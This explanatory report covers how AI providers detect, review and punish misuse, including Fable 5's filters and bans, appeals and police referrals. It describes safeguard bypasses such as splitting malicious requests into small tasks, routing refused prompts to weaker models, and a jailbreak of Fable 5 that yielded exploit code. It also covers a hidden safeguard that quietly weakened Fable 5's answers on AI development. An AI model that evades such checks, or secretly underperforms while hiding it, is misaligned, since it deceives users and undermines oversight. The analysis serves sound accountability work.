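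Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the group's agents collected public military material of interest to the Chinese state. But the report doesn't name any government body that gave the group orders. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The group may have worked for the state, but its members could also have been collecting security flaws to sell or developing skills to show an employer.

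### Biology research with an unclear purpose

Anthropic presents five biology cases in the same report but says what raised the flag in only one. In May 2026, its biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with all the related exchanges. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Anthropic investigated despite the blocks, partly because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

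The investigation uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic had missed it partly because the platform sent traffic through a service with zero data retention, which hid the content. In May, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit material about the chikungunya research, and Anthropic infers from this that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

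| Research | What the classifiers did | How far the activity had gone | Why the purpose is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked the grant application | The researchers later had results to write up | Similar work can lead to vaccines, but a military institute was involved |
| Avian influenza | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Early planning, probably with access to virus samples | It could help identify dangerous natural strains |
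| Poxviruses | Blocked nothing | Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken the virus |
| Venoms | Blocked little | The researcher had built a database and design software | The goal was painkillers, but the database also covered paralysing toxins |
| Toxins | Blocked little | The researcher was redesigning toxins on a computer | The framing was medical, but the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague |

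The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, because the models could not do expert-level biology. This estimate is plausible, but Anthropic is assessing its own models.

The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, while these researchers were designing new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for using Claude from regions it does not serve. It could establish this without deciding what the research was for.

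Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential. The figure can't be used to estimate how common such research is among all Claude users, because Anthropic looked only at activity connected with those institutions.

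The press made the cases sound more definite than Anthropic did. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic used that phrase in its report to describe laboratory evaluations of the models. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat to which Claude is contributing.

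### What the companies count

OpenAI also reports case by case. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven operations: four covert influence operations, two scams and one case of what it calls "virtual targeting". Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected one influence operation with activity on X by matching the text of six tweets, each from a different account, to a batch of comments that one ChatGPT account had generated.

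Google has a broader view of attacks because it owns Mandiant, a company that organisations hire after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini and the group's own research. It can therefore include attacks discovered through a victim, even if the attacker never used a Google model. A newer edition covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools.

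Google's most striking finding in May was an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that Google's discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

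| Publication | What it counts | How the company found the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Operations, often with numbers of accounts or targets | Detection systems, investigations and outside tips |
| Anthropic, cyber analysis | 832 banned accounts | Automated safeguards and investigators |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Seven operations | Activity on ChatGPT accounts, compared with material elsewhere |
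| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Attackers' uses of AI | Break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Gemini and its own research |

These counts cannot show which company has the most misuse or the best monitoring. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, which would count as 29 accounts but only one operation. The number of customers and the number of flagged instances can differ even more, as in the child-abuse case from August 2026.

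Adding the companies' cases together would also count some operations twice. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. Those companies could have reported the same operation.

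### What outsiders can check

Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but a poor basis for estimating how often.

The same problem affects Anthropic's conclusion that AI's role in cyber operations has become increasingly autonomous. Investigators who select novel cases will tend to select autonomous ones, even if most misuse has changed little. Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but Anthropic may also have missed misuse. The report gives no count of operations that Anthropic missed or found late, so readers cannot tell which explanation is better.

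The same doubt applies to the full report on the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Anthropic called its safeguards "generally effective".

Outsiders can confirm, for example, that the six tweets in OpenAI's report exist, or that Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, published a post that Anthropic says matches Claude's text exactly. But only the companies can confirm that their models wrote the words.

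Other investigations support parts of the reports. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a commercial surveillance product that closely matches one that a user was building with Claude in 2026. In July 2026 Microsoft reported on the method used in hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to Russian spies. This evidence makes it more likely that the operations were real but does not show how much AI contributed to them.

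Readers therefore have to take the companies' word. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions.

The companies have reasons to withhold details. In the biology cases, Anthropic left out the names of institutions and countries, as well as some of the biological agents and techniques. It says identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that uncertainty about the researchers' aims was part of the reason. Publishing the exact prompts that got past Claude's safeguards would presumably help other people get past them too.

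These are good reasons to keep names and methods out of a public report. They do not explain the lack of totals, since the number of operations that Anthropic found late would not identify anyone. An independent body could also examine the records confidentially and publish only whether they support the company's account.

Some of the most believable passages in Anthropic's reports describe Claude's failures, which a company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would have left out. Claude refused to write a report for an actor linked to Chinese local security services, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to be put under "control". In an Iranian malware case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

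Other conclusions fit Anthropic's product plans. It concludes from the venom and toxin cases that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. The cases show that a classifier cannot reliably tell a medical purpose from a harmful one, but five selected cases cannot rule out other safe arrangements.

### Estimating how many cases nobody caught

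A provider can compare the cases that two independent detectors caught to estimate how many it missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch already has marks.

Suppose detector A finds 100 real cases of misuse, detector B finds 80, and 40 cases are on both lists. Detector A found 40 of B's 80 cases, or half. If B's cases are typical, A finds half of all cases, so its 100 cases imply a total of 200:

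total = (cases found by A × cases found by B) ÷ cases found by both

total = (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200.

Together the detectors found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 different cases out of an estimated 200, so neither detector found about 60. Chance alone could move the estimated total by about 30 in either direction.

The estimate is too low if the detectors tend to find the same cases. Suppose there are 500 cases, and detector A finds 100 of them and detector B finds 80. If the detectors were independent, about 16 cases would be on both lists, and the formula would give the correct answer, (100 × 80) ÷ 16 = 500. But if both detectors easily find careless users and rarely find careful ones, the overlap might be 40. The formula would then give (100 × 80) ÷ 40 = 200, which is 300 too low.

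A provider's own detectors usually have this problem. They may rely on similar training data, and investigators often start from an automatic flag, as they did in the chikungunya case. In the extreme case, if investigators look only at accounts the classifiers have flagged, all 80 of their cases are among the classifiers' 100, and the formula gives a total of 100 however many cases the classifiers missed.

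Anthropic found its 832 banned accounts through both automated safeguards and investigations. To apply the formula, it would have to know how many accounts each method found by itself, before the teams shared results. It would also have to decide whether to count accounts or operations, because if it counted accounts, one operation with 29 of them could distort the overlap.

Tips from other organisations would make a better second detector, because people outside Anthropic do not start from its flags. If Anthropic recorded how many of the operations in these tips it already knew about, it would have a direct estimate of the share it catches. That estimate would be too high if outsiders and Anthropic both tend to notice clumsy operations, as they may. But outsiders usually notice an influence operation after its posts appear, while Anthropic can find it during preparation and stop it before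 anyone else can see it. Operations stopped that early would not appear in the tips, which would make the estimate too low.

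## What happens after a flag?

Before acting on a flag, a provider has to decide whether the user broke a rule, how serious the violation was and whether anyone outside the company needs to know. Mistakes do more harm as the response gets more severe. Wrongly stopping an answer may delay the user by a few minutes, but a wrongful ban can take away a tool that a whole company uses, and a wrongful report can send police to someone's home.

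### From a changed answer to a ban

| Response | When providers use it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or stopped answer | A classifier detects a likely violation during the conversation | One answer |
| Closer review | A flag is unclear or suggests serious harm | Nothing yet |
| Warning | The provider believes that a user's prompts break its policy | Nothing yet |
| Restricted feature | An account misuses a particular tool, such as computer use | That feature |
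| Usage cap | Requests look like an attempt to copy the model | Some volume |
| Hold on an organisation | The organisation's activity is unusual | Access through that organisation |
| Ban | The user breaks the rules repeatedly, or once very seriously | The account, and sometimes the person's other accounts |

The action taken after a flag depends on how severe the violation is, whether the user has broken the rules before and what the law requires, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location.

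Some violations lead straight to a ban. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, its child safety team reports every upload of, or request for, child sexual abuse material and immediately bans the accounts involved. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar zero-tolerance policy for using OpenAI's tools to help commit violence.

Because a banned person can open another account, OpenAI also tries to find the person's other accounts and block new ones. This doesn't always work. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that the operator of the covert platform in the chikungunya case returned with new identities. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform also passed it to models with weaker safeguards, so another model may have answered it instead.

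### When the account belongs to a business

Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach a threshold, so a business with thousands of users can reach it even if each user causes only one or two violations. The business can respond more precisely if it knows which users caused the violations, which is why OpenAI recommends safety identifiers.

Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold. Members whose own accounts are in good standing see the hold when they log in and can request a review.

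NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes an apparently mistaken ban. Pato Molina, the chief technology officer of the Argentine financial company Belo, wrote that Anthropic had shut down more than 60 of the company's accounts without warning. Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed many signals of policy violations, but Molina said he did not know which rule the company had broken. Anthropic later restored access, and Molina concluded that the ban had been a false positive.

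The article includes no explanation from Anthropic. If Molina is right, human review failed to correct the mistake. A reviewer who looks mainly at the signals behind a flag may simply confirm it.

### Who reviews a flag, and in what order?

At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can find a violation, request a more detailed review, lower the case's priority or dismiss it. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and use structured criteria to assess the overall risk. When someone appears to be planning to hurt others, a small team that can ban accounts reviews the conversation, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

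Anthropic's reviewers can use harm tiers and priority scores to decide what to read first. If 10,000 flags arrive each day and reviewers can read 1,000, the other 9,000 have to wait, and reviewers may never see a serious case that has a low score.

Users can report harmful content too, but they may not hear back. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the account of a supposed 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports about harmful ChatGPT answers. They received one reply in two weeks (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The test counted only replies, so OpenAI may have reviewed some of the other reports without answering.

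OpenAI and Anthropic combine automatic detection with human review on their own products. Microsoft's Azure service does the same, except for customers it exempts from human review. OpenAI's reviewers can look for a pattern over time. Google Cloud, however, may start logging prompts to most of its own models only after a flag, so someone investigating the flag may have no record of what the customer did earlier.

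### Appeals and reversals

Users banned by Anthropic can still log in, fill out an appeal form, delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service and may act against people who abuse the complaints process. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets users challenge certain decisions through the company's complaints system and then through an out-of-court body.

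Anthropic publishes totals every six months. The newest figures below come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the older ones from the January 2026 edition, the August 2025 edition and an earlier version called *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals ÷ bans | Reversals ÷ appeals |
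|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break down the bans by reason, and many may be unrelated to harmful requests. Until mid-2025, its description of enforcement mentioned only the usage policy, but it now also covers the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

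Some indirect evidence suggests that many accounts break those access rules. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, a Russian news report, repeats an estimate that the newspaper Vedomosti based on Anthropic's stock-market filing. By that estimate, unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries brought in 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026. Anthropic said it keeps receiving payments from such accounts until it finds and blocks them.

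The 10.6% reversal rate may be too low because it includes appeals that Anthropic had not yet decided. Anthropic's help page warns of longer-than-usual response times. If the company had decided only half of the appeals, it would have reversed about 21% of the bans it reconsidered. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

A low appeal rate does not show that the bans were correct. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, but an innocent user may also give up or open a new account. If 1% of the roughly 11 million uncontested bans in early 2026 were mistakes, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 110,000 accounts without receiving an appeal, more than twice the number of bans it reversed.

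The error rate across all bans is probably lower than 10.6%, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. A better estimate would require reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

Social media companies reverse far more of their decisions. Maynard calculates in *DSA appeals* that very large platforms in the EU fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million. The comparison is loose because many of these complaints concern individual posts, and Maynard counts only complaints with a disclosed outcome. A high reversal rate can mean that a company makes many mistakes or that it is willing to correct them.

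OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, has no totals for bans or appeals. The company publishes separate data for the EU. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so the suspension figures don't show how many accounts were actually suspended. If OpenAI takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both.

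### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US providers report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline, which dates from 1998, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement.

| Company | Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
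| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | not given | 613 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | not given | 5,005 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | not given |

Neither column gives the number of offenders. OpenAI explains that one report can contain several images or videos, and that it may send several reports about the same user or image. It also sends supplementary reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as ongoing abuse of a child.

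Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, so its 2026 figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. The company also expanded its detection. In early 2025 it described only matching uploads with known images, while later editions also describe classifiers that can find new ones. Known images still accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports in early 2026, while the classifier for new images accounted for 2,018. Another 193 concerned offences such as grooming or trafficking. These categories don't account for the remaining 254 reports.

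OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The companies differ in their number of users, their products and possibly what they report, so abuse isn't necessarily eight times as common on OpenAI's services. A single customer can also distort the totals, since the instances behind Anthropic's August 2026 case could become one report or many.

### When should a provider call the police?

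OpenAI has its own threshold for contacting the police about threats of violence, which came under scrutiny after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Canadian police alleged that Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

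In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered both a ban and a referral to the police. They found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not refer the case. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral.

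Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, gives a less favourable account in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Citing press reports, it claims that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that leaders overruled some employees who wanted to contact the police. According to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted investigators after the shooting.

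OpenAI's threshold for referring a case was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in Seek Your Sounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*. The company has kept nearly the same wording but now requires less evidence. According to O’Leary, reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account.

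O'Leary writes that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria several months before her letter, but she doesn't mention any review of earlier bans. If the new criteria took effect before the shooting, reviewing old cases might have led to a referral in time. When a provider changes its threshold, it should recheck at least the most serious cases that fell just below the old one.

The ban had little effect. OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account only after the authorities released the suspect's name, even though the company had a system for detecting users who return after a ban. It promised the Canadian government that it would improve this system, periodically reassess its detection thresholds and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

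The case for a lower threshold is that people who plan violence may never tell a chatbot when or where they will act. The police may also know things the company does not, such as earlier threats or access to weapons, and a conversation that looks ambiguous to OpenAI could give them the evidence they lack.

But a lower threshold exposes more innocent people to the police. OpenAI argues that an unexpected visit can be distressing, especially for a young person. Users who fear such a visit, including people who are writing fiction or looking for help, may also stop discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot.

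Suppose 20 users are planning attacks. With a strict threshold, a company reports eight of them and 500 harmless users, while with a looser one it reports 14 of them and 5,000 harmless users. The looser threshold catches six more people planning attacks, but 750 more harmless users are reported for each one. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone, so it can't be used to estimate the real numbers.

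Evaluating the new threshold requires knowing how many people OpenAI refers to the police and what the police find. OpenAI instead publishes how often governments ask it for data. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months. These figures do not show how often OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative.

Providers can sometimes contact someone other than the police. OpenAI has said that, to protect users' privacy, it does not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may notify the parent that the teenager might be in acute distress, without sharing the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact for the same purpose.

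### What the law requires

In the United States, federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, but does not require them to search for it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. Providers have no comparable general duty to report every user who breaks a usage policy.

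Newer laws on AI incidents cover much rarer events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Such incidents include injuries caused by a loss of control over a model and harm from certain catastrophic risks. Ordinary fraud or a violent conversation by itself would not qualify.

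Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or major damage to property, so a flag alone would not normally require a report.

The DSA comes closest to requiring a report before anyone gets hurt. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it has information that raises a suspicion of a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety. The threat does not have to be imminent, so the threshold is lower than OpenAI's. It is less clear how far the duty covers private conversations with a chatbot, because it applies only to hosting services. Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency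 Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA.

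## What do strict filters cost legitimate users?

Monitoring can harm legitimate users even if no provider ever warns or bans them. A classifier that blocks too much leaves a biologist with a weaker answer, or a security tester with no answer at all. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic deliberately made the model's filters broader than any it had used before, then revised them several times in two months.

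### A deliberately broad filter

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they block requests that have only a small chance of being harmful so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so it expected many of the false positives.

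Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and Anthropic did not want to withhold the model from everyone else in the meantime.

When a classifier flagged a request to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

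That figure counts sessions, and a long session has many chances to trigger a classifier. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean the classifiers flagged about 0.26% of requests. This is still about five times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's probe-based cascade refused in its trial. The rate also differs greatly between users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and nearly all of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate could stay below 5% while biologists hardly ever got an answer from Fable 5.

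Some of the flagged questions were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the weaker Opus 4.8 the day after the launch. A day later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. The mistake did little harm because Opus 4.8 can explain what a protein is, but a fallback matters more when a question is hard enough to need the stronger model.

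### What users lose in a fallback

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how the company's own apps fall back from Fable to Opus when a classifier flags text in a conversation. Opus answers under its own name and stays selected for the rest of the conversation. The user can switch back, but Fable may fall back again because the flagged text is still there. The classifiers also check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a programmer who asks for help with a folder could trigger a fallback because it contains an old security report.

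Developers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a blocked request ends with a stop reason, so an application built on Fable could halt in the middle of a task.

The user may also pay for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation or frontier-model classifiers stop before any output appears, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It does not charge for requests stopped this early in other categories, including cybersecurity. Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories where it charges, but gives no figures.

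Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares a later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average loss is small, but someone who works only in a blocked field would lose far more.

Outsiders have trouble measuring how much usefulness legitimate users lose to strict filters. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a benchmark score measured without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on biology tests because the newer models'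 safeguards make them refuse risky tasks.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

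Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but other researchers who have the report could repeat the comparison.

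Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more. If the technique gave attackers nothing that weaker models couldn't, the new classifier prevented little direct harm and made the product worse for programmers. It may still have been worthwhile if the technique could later have given attackers something more dangerous, or if the government would not otherwise have lifted the controls.

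### Fewer fallbacks in biology

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with comments from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Users could now get Fable's help with things like laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

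| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on harmful requests | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with broad filters | No rate given | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of all sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks one known technique in over 99% of cases | More false flags in ordinary coding; no rate given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | Still "generally" triggers; no rate given | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

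None of these changes comes with both a recall and a false-positive rate, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the August improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one. The 85% reduction also covers all biology fallbacks, not only mistaken ones. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were mistakes and the new classifier still catches the other 50. Then 100 of the 150 remaining fallbacks would be mistakes.

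Professional biologists gained much less. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Useful and dangerous work can look alike. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

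### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, which Anthropic disclosed in the system card but left out of the launch post's list of safeguards. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, including work on training systems or AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and without telling the user that the answer was worse.

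According to the system card passage quoted in Interconnects, Anthropic could impose this restriction by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations, or giving the model a small amount of additional training. Lambert notes that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect only a small percentage of users.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for withholding help and for hiding that it did so. It withheld help because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to break those terms.

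Anthropic hid the safeguard partly because users can probe visible ones. Willison (2026) quotes another reason in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: a hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Lambert called a model that gets less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned AI". He could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work on models, and he suspected the restriction served mainly to protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Understanding AI reports that other critics worried about harm to academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research. According to Fortune (2026), the objectors included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

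Anthropic's worry about other developers is a reason to withhold help, but it does not by itself justify hiding that help was withheld. A hidden false positive can also do more damage than a visible one. Suppose a researcher asks Fable 5 to implement a new training method, and the model writes a poor version without telling her. The method fails, and she may abandon a good idea. If she had seen a notice that Opus wrote the code, she could have checked the result or used another model. She also can't report the mistake because she doesn't know about it, and Anthropic relies on such reports to narrow its filters.

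Late on 10 June, one day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. A company spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the classifiers improved. Some researchers may therefore get the weaker model for requests that the narrower, hidden safeguard would not have affected, but they will know when this happens. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

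### Four kinds of security work

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
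| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malicious software | Allow |

Defenders sometimes need the prohibited techniques too. Anthropic bans them because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do, or because the possible harm is very large. These classifiers don't cover fraud or game cheating, though other classifiers may block some of both.

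In practice, the boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. The table lists malware analysis as benign, but the October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* includes it in the work that classifiers may interrupt. AppSec Santa (2026) gives an example from before Fable 5. The author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to explain the code of a worm that targeted the tool. Claude Code refused and linked to the usage policy and the verification programme.

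The same request can also be blocked now and allowed later. Anthropic blocks searches for flaws that only Fable could find, but considers it beneficial to allow searches for flaws that many models can find. As other models improve, more searches should become permissible. This helps defenders, but it also lets a less careful company lower the standard for everyone by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards.

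### Grading a safeguard failure

Each time someone bypasses a safeguard, the provider has to decide whether to tighten its classifiers. If it reacts strongly to every minor bypass, false positives accumulate. Anthropic has therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

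Reviewers score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it.

The sum determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower. If the jailbreak doesn't help attackers do more than they could with existing tools, scoring stops immediately and the level is CJS-0.

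Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would rate zero.

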